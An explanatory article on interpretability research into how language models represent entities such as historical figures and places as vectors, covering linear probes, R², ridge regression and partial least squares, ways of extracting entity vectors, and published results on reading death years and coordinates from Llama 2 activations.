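# Reading out and combining concept representations inside language models

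## How a language model represents a person or place as a vector

A language model computes how likely each possible continuation of a text is. In doing so, it computes many intermediate numbers, arranged in lists called vectors. Interpretability research tries to work out what these numbers represent, and one branch of it studies entities, the particular people, places, organisations and works that names refer to. After the name "Isaac Newton", a text may go on to his death, his birthplace or his quarrel with Leibniz, so training tends to produce vectors that help predict any of these. There is evidence that facts about an entity can be computed directly from its vectors, without asking the model anything in words. *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023) took the vectors that the Llama 2 models compute for the names of historical figures and showed that a simple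 weighted sum of the numbers predicted death years, even for figures that were not used to choose the weights.

### From a name to a vector

A model first splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. "Isaac Newton" may become two tokens, "Isaac" and "Newton". Rarer names split into more pieces, and different models split them in different places. The model then looks up each token's row in a large table. The row is a vector of 4,096 numbers in the smallest Llama 2 model and 8,192 in the largest. At this stage, "Newton" has the same vector whether the text is about the physicist or the city in Massachusetts.

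The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (GPT-3 has 96). A layer has two parts. Attention moves information from the vectors of earlier tokens into the vector of the current one, and a feed-forward block then works on each token's vector separately. Neither part replaces the vector. Each adds its output to what is already there, and *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) writes the whole update as

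$$h^{l} = h^{l-1} + a^{l} + f^{l}$$

where $h^{l}$ is a token's vector after layer $l$, $a^{l}$ is the output of attention and $f^{l}$ the output of the feed-forward block. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. At any depth it equals the token's original row plus everything that the layers so far have added. A layer "reads" from the stream by multiplying it by a matrix and "writes" to it by addition.

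For the token "Newton", attention can bring in the information that "Isaac" came before, and the feed-forward blocks can add associations with the full name, such as physics, England and the seventeenth century. Attention in these models draws only on earlier tokens, so the vector for "Isaac" cannot reflect whether the surname that follows is Newton or Asimov. After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream by one more matrix to get a score for every token in its list, then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

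Here, an activation is the list of numbers that a model computes at one layer for one token. Usage varies, and *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) treats "activations" and "representations" as synonyms. GPT-3 has 96 layers, so a two-token name leaves 192 activations in the residual stream, not counting the two rows from the embedding table. An entity vector for Newton is one of these activations, or an average of several, that a researcher treats as representing him.

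We should look for what the residual stream holds in combinations of its numbers, since there is no reason to expect any single number to represent, say, Newton's death year. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, and the model would behave exactly as before. After the rotation, each number would be a mixture of all the old ones.

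### A probe worked by hand

The simplest combination is a weighted sum. Take an activation with only three numbers, (0.5, −1, 2), and let it stand for Newton. Take three weights, (100, 30, −20). The dot product of the two lists comes from multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results:

$$100 \times 0.5 + 30 \times (-1) + (-20) \times 2 = 50 - 30 - 40 = -20$$

Adding a constant of 1750 gives 1730. Newton died in 1727, so this prediction of his death year is three years late. A linear probe consists of weights and a constant like these, chosen using examples with known answers. The same probe can be applied unchanged to other people. All the activations below are invented.

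| Entity | Activation | Predicted death year | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isaac Newton | (0.5, −1, 2) | 1730 | 1727 |
| Albert Einstein | (2, 0.5, 1) | 1945 | 1955 |
| Marie Curie | (1.8, 0.1, 1) | 1913 | 1934 |

The weights can be pictured as an arrow in a space with three axes. An activation's dot product with the arrow depends only on how far the activation extends along it, so moving the activation at right angles to the arrow doesn't change the prediction. Adding (1, 0, 5) to Newton's activation contributes 100 − 100 = 0, and the prediction stays at 1730. Adding (1, 0.3, −0.2), which is a hundredth of the weight vector, moves the activation along the arrow and raises the prediction by 113 years, to 1843. The direction of the arrow is what people mean by a direction for a property. In a real model, the death year might take up one direction out of several thousand, leaving many others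 for different information about Newton. For a yes-or-no property, such as whether someone was a physicist, the probe outputs yes when the weighted sum is above a threshold.

### Training data, test data and R²

To find the weights, a researcher collects names with known death years, runs each name through the model, saves the activations, and lets a computer choose the weights and constant that make the squared errors as small as possible. (With thousands of weights, variants such as ridge regression and partial least squares keep the fit in check.)

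A good fit on those names proves very little, because the toy probe has four adjustable numbers (three weights and a constant) and can in general match any four people to any four years exactly, even random years. A probe on the smallest Llama 2 model has 4,096 weights and can do the same for about four thousand people. The researcher therefore fits the probe on some of the names, the training data, and tests it on the rest, the test data. A probe that has only memorised its training names will predict poorly on new ones.

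The usual score on test data is R², the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (\text{actual} - \text{predicted})^2}{\sum (\text{actual} - \text{mean})^2}$$

Suppose the three people in the table are the test data. Their death years have a mean of 1872, and the squared distances from that mean add up to 31,758. The probe's errors are 3, 10 and 21 years, whose squares add up to 550. R² is then 1 − 550/31,758, or about 0.98. Perfect predictions would give 1, guessing 1872 for everybody would give 0, and worse guesses would give a negative score. For example, swapping the predictions for Newton and Einstein would lower R² to about −2.1.

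The score also depends on how widely the test values spread. If we drop Newton and keep the same predictions for Einstein and Curie, who died only 21 years apart, R² falls to about −1.45. A probe can therefore be very good at distinguishing the eighteenth century from the twentieth but useless for distinguishing dates within a single generation.

### The linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis proposes that models represent properties of their input as directions in activation space, which would explain why a weighted sum can read them out. The hypothesis has roots in older work on static word vectors, which give each word one fixed vector regardless of context. The design of the models makes the hypothesis somewhat plausible. Every layer begins by multiplying the residual stream by a matrix, which amounts to taking many dot products at once, so a later layer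 can pick up in one step anything that lies along a direction.

The linear representation hypothesis comes in several versions. In one, from *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026), an activation is a sum of vectors, one per concept. Newton's activation would be a vector for "physicist" plus a vector for "English" and so on. The natural extension to a quantity such as time is a single vector with a coefficient that is smaller for Newton than for Einstein. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong version, in which every feature a network uses is a direction, from a weak one, in which some are. The strong version could fail for the days of the week, because Sunday leads back to Monday, which a circle can represent but a straight line cannot. The weak version can't be refuted, because any feature that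 turned out not to be a direction would count as an exception.

Lee and colleagues therefore want each claim of linear representation tied to a specific model, layer, property and set of inputs. The property counts as linearly represented in that layer if some set of weights and a constant bring the average error below a tolerance stated in advance. By this standard, "Llama 2 represents time linearly" is incomplete because it doesn't specify the layer, the inputs or the tolerance.

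"Direction" can refer to either a probe's weights or the difference between two activations. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that these are different kinds of object, though a computer stores both as lists of the same length. In the toy example, going from Newton to Einstein means adding (1.5, 1.5, −1), while the probe's weights, scaled so that the first entry matches, are (1.5, 0.45, −0.3), which point in a different direction. The two also respond differently to a change of units. If the first number in every activation becomes ten times as large, the first entry of the difference also grows tenfold, but the probe's first weight has to shrink from 100 to 10 to give the same years. So a probe that predicts accurately does not necessarily give the right vector to add to Newton's activation to make him a later figure.

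### Decodable, linear, used

If a probe predicts death years well on test data, the death year is decodable, meaning that a weighted sum of the activations can extract information about it. This doesn't show that the model represents time along a line, or that it uses such a line when it answers questions, although people often infer both.

A linear probe can decode dates from a model even if the model doesn't arrange them along a line. For example, a model might use three numbers only to mark the century in which someone died, with (1, 0, 0) for the eighteenth, (0, 1, 0) for the nineteenth and (0, 0, 1) for the twentieth. A probe with weights (1750, 1850, 1950) would place Newton's death 23 years too late and Einstein's 5 years too early. Yet any two of these vectors are equally far apart, and nothing in the model places the nineteenth century between the other two. The order comes from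 the researcher's labels. Gurnee and Tegmark raise the same concern about maps, since a probe could predict latitude fairly well even if the model recorded only which country a city is in. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) also treats linear representation and linear access as separate assumptions. A linear probe that finds nothing is inconclusive too, because, as Lee and colleagues note, the information may still be there in a form that no weighted sum can extract.

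A probe's accuracy doesn't show whether the model uses the information the probe finds. Belinkov (2021) explains in *Probing Classifiers* that the model and the probe are trained at different times and for different purposes, and that the probe's accuracy is measured without reference to the model's output. According to Elhage and colleagues, whatever a layer adds to the residual stream stays there until another layer removes it, so a probe can find a by-product of an earlier computation that the rest of the model doesn't use. In the toy example, adding (1, 0.3, −0.2) to Newton's activation raises the probe's prediction by 113 years. If the rest of the model reads the activation only through the weights (0, 2, 3), the same addition changes what it reads by 2 × 0.3 − 3 × 0.2 = 0, so its answer to "When did Newton die?" stays the same.

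Researchers can test whether a model uses the information a probe finds by changing the activation while the model runs and checking whether its answer changes accordingly. Inspecting the probe's weights can't replace this test, a point *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) makes in its title. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis in Language Models*, by Park, Choe and Veitch, connects measurement by probes and control by intervention within one mathematical framework. Lee and colleagues object that the 2024 version of the theory covers only the final layer, whereas most probing looks at middle layers. From a probe alone, it is safe to conclude only that the information can be decoded.

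### Quantities, comparisons and relations

The answer to "When did Newton die?" is a number about one entity, so the obvious tool is a probe on that entity's vector.

Answering "Did Newton die before Einstein?" requires comparing two vectors, one for each person. Subtracting the probe's estimates of their death years gives 1730 − 1945 = −215, so Newton died first. The probe's constant term cancels in the subtraction, so applying its weights directly to the difference between the two activations gives the same result. The probe's errors would have to add up to more than two centuries to reverse the answer, so a probe that estimates dates poorly may still put them in the right order. This calculation doesn't show whether the model itself uses subtraction to answer such questions.

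The answer to "Where was Newton born?" is another entity, the hamlet of Woolsthorpe in Lincolnshire. Getting from one entity to the other requires an operation that turns Newton's vector into something close to Woolsthorpe's, or a score computed from both vectors that is high when the person was born in the place. The operation must also work for other people, because one that takes Newton to Woolsthorpe but fails to take Einstein to Ulm has only stored a fact about Newton. Probes that read off quantities are not enough, since birthplaces do not lie on a scale. Two probes could perhaps read off a birthplace's latitude and longitude, but the answer to "Who was his teacher?" has no such coordinates.

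## Extracting one vector for one entity

To compare Newton with Einstein, or to get from Newton to his birthplace, Woolsthorpe, a researcher needs a vector for Newton, and a large model computes hundreds of candidates. The researcher has to choose the layer, the token and the text around the name, then decide whether to average several activations or subtract a baseline. No single method is best for every purpose, since a vector that is better for recovering someone's name can be worse for recovering facts about them.

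### The text around the name

The simplest prompt is the name alone. Gurnee and Tegmark started with this, then tried putting other text before the name. Asking for the fact, as in "What is the latitude and longitude of" a place, made little or no difference to how well probes could read coordinates and dates. Hinting that the place was in the United States or New York City, which they tried because many places share names such as City Hall, also made little or no difference. Because the question came before the name, the model could have tailored the name's vector to it. The question barely helped, which fits their suggestion that training favours vectors suited to any question that might follow.

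Putting ten random tokens before the name lowered accuracy by a surprising amount, perhaps partly because Gurnee and Tegmark drew new tokens for each name. The probe's constant term can absorb a shift that is the same for every vector, but text that differs from name to name shifts each vector differently and adds noise. Writing names entirely in capitals also lowered accuracy, though less. Gurnee and Tegmark suspect that capitals interfere with how the model combines a name's tokens, and a tokenizer that keeps "Newton" whole may well split "NEWTON" into pieces.

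An entity's vector can also contain information about other entities in the prompt. *Slot Machines* (2026) trained separate linear classifiers to predict the traits of up to eight entities from the activations at period tokens. Accuracy was high for the current entity and still elevated for the previous one, and some information about the first entity persisted throughout. These activations came from periods, not names, but the results are a reason to be cautious about taking Einstein's vector from a text that has just discussed Newton.

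### Why the last token of the name

The last token of a name is a sensible place to read out a vector for the entity. In "Isaac Newton", the vector for "Isaac" cannot reflect the surname, so the last token is the first whose vector can reflect the whole name. Later tokens bring in other material. However, this doesn't guarantee that the model gathers facts about Newton at the last token.

The classic evidence that it does comes from Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023). *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* found that a model first enriches the vector at the subject's last token, and that attention then typically extracts the requested attribute from it. To find out which parts do the enriching, Geva and colleagues zeroed the output of either the feed-forward or the attention blocks at that token over ten consecutive layers of GPT-2, then measured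 how many of the subject's attributes they could still read from the vector at layer 40. Removing the early feed-forward outputs cut this number by about 88%, while removing the attention outputs cut it by less than 30%. For "Isaac Newton was born in", this would mean that early feed-forward blocks do most of the enriching at "Newton", and attention later carries the birthplace to "in", where the model has to produce it.

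Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025), in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, removed one block at a time from Phi-2, a 32-layer model newer than GPT-2, and compared the resulting vector with the original. Apart from the first layer, no single block made a noticeable difference. This is compatible with the GPT-2 result if several blocks add overlapping information, since removing one would then have little effect but removing ten would have a noticeable one. The two studies also used different measures, and a vector could lose a particular fact while still pointing in almost the same direction. Morand and colleagues conclude that the model builds the vector gradually, with no layer at which it is complete.

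The last token also has to belong to the right name. About a quarter of the place names in Gurnee and Tegmark's world dataset ended with a state or province, as in "Dallas County, Iowa", where the last token belongs to Iowa. They rewrote such names as "Iowa's Dallas County". For newspaper headlines, they got better results by adding a period and reading the activation there, perhaps because the model summarises the sentence at the period. A headline describes an event in many words, so this result doesn't show that a period would help with "Isaac Newton".

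### Which layer

The best layer depends on what the vector is for. If the aim is to tell which entity a name refers to, early layers do well. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) measured how well vectors for the same entity cluster together and apart from those for other entities, with 1 as a perfect score. In the smallest Llama 2 model, vectors for Georgia the country and Georgia the US state were mixed together at layer 0 but clearly separate by layer 8. The overall score for ambiguous names rose from 0.38 to 0.87 between those layers. For entities that go by several names, the score rose from 0.30 to 0.81, then fell in later layers. Sakata and colleagues suggest that predicting the next word interferes in those later layers.

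Layer 8 is only a quarter of the way through that model. Gurnee and Tegmark found that the accuracy of reading out dates and coordinates rose until about the halfway point, then levelled off. Early layers can apparently identify which Georgia a text means before later layers have finished adding facts about the place.

Researchers often try every layer and report the best one. If they pick it by its score on the test data, the reported score is somewhat too high, because a layer can score highest partly by luck. Choosing the layer on separate data avoids this bias.

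### Three recipes

The most direct recipe takes one activation as it stands. If $T$ is the position of the name's last token, the entity vector from layer $l$ is

$$v = h^{l}_{T}$$

This keeps everything the model has computed at that position, including facts about Newton but also traces of the surrounding text, the spelling of the last token and predictions about the next word. It leaves out information available only at other positions.

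To reduce the influence of any one text, a researcher can put the name in $K$ different contexts $c_1, \dots, c_K$ and take the mean:

$$\bar{v} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} h^{l}_{T_k}(c_k)$$

Here $T_k$ is the position of the name's last token in context $c_k$. If each activation is roughly a part for Newton plus an unrelated part for the context, the context part of the mean shrinks as $1/\sqrt{K}$, so averaging over sixteen contexts reduces it to a quarter. Averaging doesn't remove anything the contexts share, so a mean over sixteen encyclopedia entries would still contain whatever marks a text as an encyclopedia entry. It also blurs real differences between contexts, such as those between Newton the physicist and Newton the Master of the Mint. Sakata and colleagues used such a mean as the centre of each entity's cluster, and excluded entities with fewer than five mentions because a mean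 of so few could be biased.

A different way to remove shared material is to subtract it. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this at the AI company Anthropic, in experiments that inject vectors into Claude models so that they can be asked about them. He gave the model the request "Tell me about X" and recorded the activation at the colon after "Assistant", the last token before the reply. He then subtracted the mean activation for 100 baseline words in the same prompt:

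$$v_X = h^{l}(\text{Tell me about } X) - \frac{1}{100}\sum_{b=1}^{100} h^{l}(\text{Tell me about } w_b)$$

The subtraction removes what the prompts have in common, including the format of the conversation and the fact that a reply is about to start. But the vector comes from a token well after the name, so it probably reflects what the model is about to write about Newton as much as what it has stored about him. The vector also depends on the baseline. Lindsey's baseline words are common nouns such as desks, gondolas and laughter. Newton and Einstein are both in his list of famous people, and after subtracting this baseline, their vectors still reflect that they are people, are famous and have proper names. A baseline of 100 other scientists would remove much of this and leave more of what sets Newton apart from them.

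Subtracting the same baseline from every vector doesn't change the differences between them or the predictions a linear probe can make. In the toy probe example, the invented activations were (0.5, −1, 2) for Newton and (2, 0.5, 1) for Einstein. If the baseline is (1, 0, 1), subtracting it gives (−0.5, −1, 1) for Newton and (1, 0.5, 0) for Einstein, and the difference between them is the same as before. The probe's weighted sum for Newton falls from −20 to −100, but raising the constant from 1750 to 1830 restores the prediction of 1730.

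Subtracting the baseline changes the two vectors' cosine similarity, the usual measure of how similar they are. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. For Newton and Einstein, the subtraction lowers it from 2.5/5.25, or about 0.48, to about −0.60. A claim that a model represents two people as similar therefore means little without a stated baseline.

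*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports statistics for 500 vectors extracted with this recipe from layer 37 of 62 in Gemma3-27B, an open model from Google. Their pairwise cosine similarities had a mean of 0.032 and a standard deviation of 0.281. Random directions in a space of 5,376 dimensions would give a standard deviation of about 0.014, so many pairs of concepts were far more alike, or far more opposed, than chance would produce. The low mean therefore doesn't show that the subtraction removed nearly everything the vectors had in common. The main axis of variation ran roughly from "facts" and "knowledge" to "confused" and "ambiguous", a contrast that isn't specific to any one concept. Lindsey also warns that his vectors may carry meanings other than the intended one.

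### Regenerating a name from one vector

If the last token's vector really stands for Isaac Newton, it should be possible to get the whole name back from it. Morand and colleagues tested this on names in news text. They took the activation $z^{l}$ at a name's last token and fed it into the bottom of the same model, where a token's row from the embedding table would normally go. With it they supplied a second vector, $\theta_l$, whose job is to make the model write out the name. They call this a task vector and learned one for each layer, leaving the model itself unchanged:

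$$\theta_l = \arg\max_{\theta} \sum_i \log p(\text{name}_i \mid z_i^{l}, \theta)$$

The same task vector has to work for every name, so it can't contain the answer for any one person. The information that identifies Newton has to come from $z^{l}$, and the model can fill in the rest from what it learned in training.

The best models reproduced up to 65% of the names in the test data exactly. Most names had at least two tokens, and the median was three. When Morand and colleagues also supplied the original sentence, Phi-2 reached 93%, since the vector then only has to indicate which name to copy. So the last token's vector often doesn't contain the whole name, even when it contains enough to pick the name out of a sentence. A vector does have room for a whole name, since they could train artificial vectors from which the model regenerated almost any name of reasonable length.

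How often a name appeared in a large collection of training text mattered more for recovering it than how many tokens it had. "Isaac Newton" should therefore be easier to recover than an obscure name of the same length.

Morand and colleagues also replaced the names with random three-token sequences and trained new task vectors. Phi-2 reproduced only 9% of these sequences without the sentence and 19% with it. They take the gap between names and random sequences as strong evidence that models have specific mechanisms for entities. Familiarity could also explain the gap, because a model has seen many of the names before and almost none of the random sequences. Common phrases that are not names, such as "on the other hand", would be a better control. Morand and colleagues acknowledge that the mechanism may extend to other meaningful units.

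They also tried to improve the vectors. One method averages the activations of all the tokens in the name, which is different from averaging over contexts. For a name that runs from position $s$ to position $T$, the vector is

$$\bar{z}^{l} = \frac{1}{T-s+1}\sum_{i=s}^{T} z_i^{l}$$

Averaging the vectors of a name's tokens made the name easier to recover. With rows of the embedding table, before any layer has run, success rose from 33% to 51%. An average contains no information about order, and "ITALY" came back as "YALIT". The last token's vector from a middle layer did better, at 64%, so it must contain more than a mixture of the name's tokens. The other method, which Morand and colleagues call cleaning, also helped. It passes the vector through a learned matrix and constant, $Wz + b$, trained to make the name easier to regenerate.

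Averaging and cleaning both made it harder to get from an entity's vector to a related entity. The researchers fitted a linear map from landmarks to their countries on 50 examples, using only landmarks whose country the model already knew. The map led to exactly the right country name in 74% of test cases with unmodified last-token vectors, and did worse with averaged or cleaned ones. Cleaning probably hurts because the matrix is trained only to preserve the name, so it can discard the country. Averaging probably hurts because it mixes in vectors like the one for "Isaac", which the model computed before reaching the surname. The experiment used a single model, but it is a good reason not to judge an entity vector by how well it reproduces a name.

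Morand and colleagues also applied the task vectors to tokens outside names, a method they call the Entity Lens. In "The City of Lights iconic landmark", the vector for "Lights" in a late layer of Phi-2 produced "Paris", and the vector for "landmark" in the last layer produced "Eiffel Tower". Neither name is in the text, so both must have come from the model.

Another of their examples is less convincing. When the lens can copy from the text "Gaston Julia and Mandelbrot meet, the latter tells", it gives "Mandelbrot" for "latter", which they treat as a sign that the model links the phrase to the right person. But the lens gives the same answer for the embedding table's row for "latter", which is identical in every text and contains nothing about Mandelbrot. The lens also tends to produce a name whether or not one is present. For example, it gave "U.S. News & World Report" for the embedding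 of "The".

### Ambiguous names and little-known people

"Newton" could mean the physicist or the city in Massachusetts, and in "Newton lies west of Boston" the clue comes after the name. Sakata and colleagues dealt with this by giving the model every sentence twice and taking the vector from the name's second occurrence, after the model has processed the whole sentence once. But the sentence may contain the answer. If it says that Newton died in 1727, a probe on the second "Newton" may find a date that the model copied from the prompt rather than recalled.

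At their best layers, the five models that Sakata and colleagues tested scored 0.8 to 0.9 on ambiguous names and 0.66 to 0.8 on entities with several names. Entities whose names are very different from each other remained difficult. For example, the basketball team Saski Baskonia, also known as Taugrés, scored 0.5 in the smallest Llama 2 model, so vectors for "Mark Twain" and "Samuel Clemens" may not be interchangeable. These scores come from vectors reduced to 20 dimensions by a method that uses the entity labels to pick the dimensions that best separate entities. The comparison with static word vectors is fair because they went through the same reduction, and they did much worse. The random vectors used as another baseline did not benefit from the labels.

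Gurnee and Tegmark avoided many ambiguous names by editing their data. The United States has 31 Washington Counties, for example, and they removed duplicates like these unless one place had at least twice the population of the next largest. They added authors to book titles, as in "Stephen King's It". They also left out obscure entities. Their historical figures are the 350 most famous people to die in each decade, judged imperfectly by the order of their entries in Wikidata, and most of their places had to pass a threshold for page views or population. Of the six datasets, probes did worst on places in New York City, most of which are relatively obscure. The results for historical figures therefore apply to well-known people and may not carry over to obscure ones.

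The names that Phi-2 failed to regenerate suggest what a vector contains in such cases. Some failures were trivial, such as "Yangon" for "Rangoon", which is the same city. Others replaced one person with a similar one. "Roberto Mancini" became "Carlo Mazzone", also an Italian from football, and "Kim Pan Keun" became "Lee Dong-kook", another Korean name. A vector for a little-known person may indicate a nationality or profession without identifying the individual. A probe will still return a death year for that vector, and could get the century right from the style of the name alone. Testing the probe on invented names in the same style would show how much of its accuracy comes from such cues.

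## Reading a quantity from an entity vector with a linear probe

A probe with more weights than training names can memorise those names when fitted by ordinary least squares, which minimises only the squared errors. To prevent this, ridge regression also penalises large weights, while partial least squares (PLS) first reduces the activations to a few directions.

### Ridge regression

Put the activations in a matrix $A$ with one row per person and the death years in a list $y$, and subtract the mean from each column of $A$ and from $y$ so that the probe's constant drops out. Ridge regression chooses the weights $w$ that minimise

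$$\|y - Aw\|^2 + \lambda \|w\|^2$$

The first term is the sum of the squared errors. The second is the sum of the squared weights, multiplied by a number $\lambda$ that the researcher sets. At the minimum the gradient is zero:

$$-2A^T(y - Aw) + 2\lambda w = 0$$

Solving for $w$ gives

$$w = (A^T A + \lambda I)^{-1} A^T y$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. With $\lambda = 0$ this is ordinary least squares, and if there are more weights than people, $A^T A$ has no inverse. Adding a positive $\lambda$ to its diagonal gives it one, so there is exactly one solution.

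An example with four invented people shows what the penalty does. Their mean death year is 1800, and each person's activation has two numbers. The table gives the values after centring.

| Death year | Distance from mean | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1650 | −150 | 10 | −3 |
| 1750 | −50 | −10 | −1 |
| 1850 | 50 | −10 | 1 |
| 1950 | 150 | 10 | 3 |

The second number follows the year exactly, at 50 years per unit, and the first number is uncorrelated with it. The two columns are uncorrelated with each other, so ridge regression can find each weight separately. Each weight is the sum of the products of number and year, divided by the sum of the squared numbers plus $\lambda$. For the first number the products add up to 0, so its weight is 0. For the second number the weight is $1000/(20 + \lambda)$, which is 50 without a penalty and 40 with $\lambda = 5$. The penalty moves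 predictions towards the mean, to 1680 for the person who died in 1650 and to 1920 for the one who died in 1950.

The squares of the first number add up to 400, so the same penalty would shrink any weight on it by about 1%, compared with 20% for the second number. The penalty shrinks weights most in directions where the activations vary little. This usually helps, because a weight in such a direction must be large to affect the prediction, and a few unusual names can determine its value. But it makes the probe worse when the property itself lies along such a direction, as it does here.

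Researchers choose $\lambda$ by cross-validation. Gurnee and Tegmark used the leave-one-out version, which predicts the value for each training name from a fit to all the others and keeps the $\lambda$ with the smallest total error. Omitting the penalty may do more harm than just lowering the test score. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026), which probes the smallest Llama 2 model for the birth years of 8,000 people, argues that unpenalised probes favour features that don't change the model's answer when a researcher edits them.

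### Death years and coordinates in Llama 2

Before 2023, researchers had looked for the coordinates of cities in word vectors and small language models, with modest results. Gurnee and Tegmark used much larger models and tens of thousands of names. Their dataset of historical figures has 37,539 people who died between 1000 BC and AD 2000, with at most 350 from each decade. Many decades, presumably the early ones, fell far short of that limit. The other five datasets cover places in the world, the United States and New York City, creative works released from 1950 to 2020, and *New York Times* headlines from 2010 to 2020. For songs, films and books, they put everything by one creator in either the training data or the test data, so that a probe could not date one Queen song using another from its training data.

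The table gives R² on test names, measured 60% of the way through each model. Each cell lists the result for the linear ridge probe first, then the result for a nonlinear probe, a neural network with 256 hidden units. The results for places cover latitude and longitude together.

| Dataset | Names | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 39,585 | 0.881 / 0.897 | 0.896 / 0.916 | 0.911 / 0.926 |
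| US places | 29,997 | 0.799 / 0.819 | 0.825 / 0.824 | 0.864 / 0.869 |
| New York City places | 19,838 | 0.219 / 0.204 | 0.237 / 0.230 | 0.359 / 0.312 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | 0.785 / 0.775 | 0.804 / 0.818 | 0.835 / 0.839 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | 0.788 / 0.746 | 0.806 / 0.808 | 0.885 / 0.884 |
| Headlines | 28,389 | 0.564 / 0.467 | 0.645 / 0.656 | 0.746 / 0.739 |

An R² of 0.835 for death years still leaves 16.5% of the variance unexplained, so the typical error is √0.165, or about 41%, of the standard deviation of the death years. If that standard deviation were 500 years (a value chosen only for illustration), the typical error would be about 200 years, not much less than the gap between Newton's death and Einstein's. A few very large errors on ancient people could account for much of the unexplained variance, but we can't tell from R² alone whether they do.

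Larger models did better on every dataset, though for death years, going from 7 to 70 billion parameters reduced the typical error by only about 12%. Probes on the Pythia models, which have between 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters, did far worse. Gurnee and Tegmark suspect this is because Pythia was trained on less data, 300 billion tokens compared with 2 trillion for Llama 2.

The nonlinear probe scored higher in nine of the eighteen comparisons, never by more than 0.02. Gurnee and Tegmark take this as strong evidence that the models represent space and time linearly, or at least that a linear probe can decode them. I put more weight on the second claim. A nonlinear probe of this kind can imitate a linear one, so when it scores 0.467 on headlines against the linear probe's 0.564, it has overfitted. On the 7B model, it has over a million weights and fewer than 40,000 names to learn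 them from. The results show that a weighted sum does about as well as anything one can fit with this much data. The activations might still hold nonlinear information that a probe trained on more data would find.

### Partial least squares

Ridge regression gives one weight vector with thousands of entries, from which it is hard to tell how many dimensions of the activations encode the date. One way to find out is to reduce the activations to a few directions, fit a probe on those, and check how many directions it needs to predict the date.

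The usual tool for the reduction is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which the activations vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. PCA does not use the death years. For the four invented people, its first direction is the first number, because the squares of that number add up to 400, compared with 20 for the second. A probe on that direction alone predicts 1800 for everyone and has an R² of 0. The death year appears only in the second component, and in a real model it might come after dozens of others.

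PLS looks for the direction whose scores have the largest covariance with the target. Among vectors $w$ of length 1, the maximum of $(Aw)^T y$ lies along

$$w_1 \propto A^T y$$

For the four people, $A^T y$ is (0, 1000), so the first PLS direction lies along the second number, and one component predicts every year exactly. To get another component, PLS removes the part of the activations that the first one explains and repeats the calculation on what is left. An ordinary regression on the component scores then gives the predictions. Covariance is correlation multiplied by the two standard deviations, so PLS still favours directions with a lot of variation, but only if they also correlate with the target.

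Gurnee and Tegmark found that the first several principal components mostly separated kinds of entity, so a probe needed more than a few components to predict well. They also scored the predictions by rank correlation, which compares only the order of the predicted and true values and is 1 when the orders match. It rose much faster than R² as they added components. They infer that the top dozen or so components put entities roughly in order, and that the probe needs the rest to convert the model's own scale into calendar years or degrees.

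In *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) replaced PCA with PLS. They took six numeric properties from the database Wikidata, sampled 1,000 popular entities for each, and asked four models questions such as "In what year was Karl Popper born?" The entity vector was the activation at the last token of the name, 30% of the way through the layers. In Llama 2 13B, seven PLS components gave an R² of 0.91 for birth year, and four were enough to reach 95% of that. R² was 0.84 for death year, 0.82 for latitude, and 0.79 for both longitude and population. When they shuffled the answers or replaced the activations with random vectors, PLS was not predictive.

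Elevation reached only 0.43 in the same model, and 0.23 in Falcon 7B. Heinzerling and Inui don't explain why. They chose the layer and token by a quick search on birth years alone, so a different layer or token may work better for elevation. A model's answers about elevation may also be erratic, which would limit how well any probe could predict them.

That last possibility arises because their target is the number the model states, whether or not it is true. If a model said that Newton was born in 1650, the correct prediction would be 1650, although he was born around the turn of 1643. Their death-year data also includes Spock, the *Star Trek* character, whose death Wikidata dates to 2263. An R² of 0.91 therefore means that much of the variation in the model's eventual answers can already be predicted from the name's vector less than a third of the way through the layers. This figure can't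 be compared directly with Gurnee and Tegmark's 0.804 for death years in the same model, because theirs measures agreement with the facts, and they used a different set of people and gave the model names without a question.

Whether seven components is a small number depends on how many dimensions the activations use. Each Llama 2 13B activation has 5,120 numbers, but Heinzerling and Inui cite estimates of only about 10 to 70 effective dimensions for other language models. Latitude took ten components in Llama 2 7B. If that model's activations varied in only ten dimensions, those components would cover the whole space, and PLS would not have isolated a smaller subspace.

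### County and company statistics

Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill (2025), economists at the Bank of England, tried the same approach in *Revealing economic facts* on quantities that probably appear much less often in training data than birth years. They collected statistics for 3,142 US counties, 401 German districts, 374 UK districts, 244 EU regions and 1,986 listed US firms. They gave Llama 3 8B unfinished sentences such as "The population in Orange County, California in 2019 was". They let the model complete each sentence, and also fitted a ridge probe to the activation at the last token in layer 25 of 32.

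This activation comes from the word "was", several tokens after the county's name, so it reflects the question as well as the place. Probes trained on a shorter prompt with only the name and the year were less accurate on the regional datasets and about as accurate for firms. To test the probe, Buckmann and colleagues held out whole states at a time and scored the probe and the written answers by rank correlation on the same entities.

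The final paper shows most of these results as charts. The figures below are from a table in an earlier version.

| Statistic | Probe | Model's written answer |
|---|---|---|
| County population | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| County unemployment rate | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| County mortgages at least 90 days overdue | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| County businesses per 100,000 people | 0.68 | 0.03 |
| Firm's total assets | 0.93 | 0.81 |
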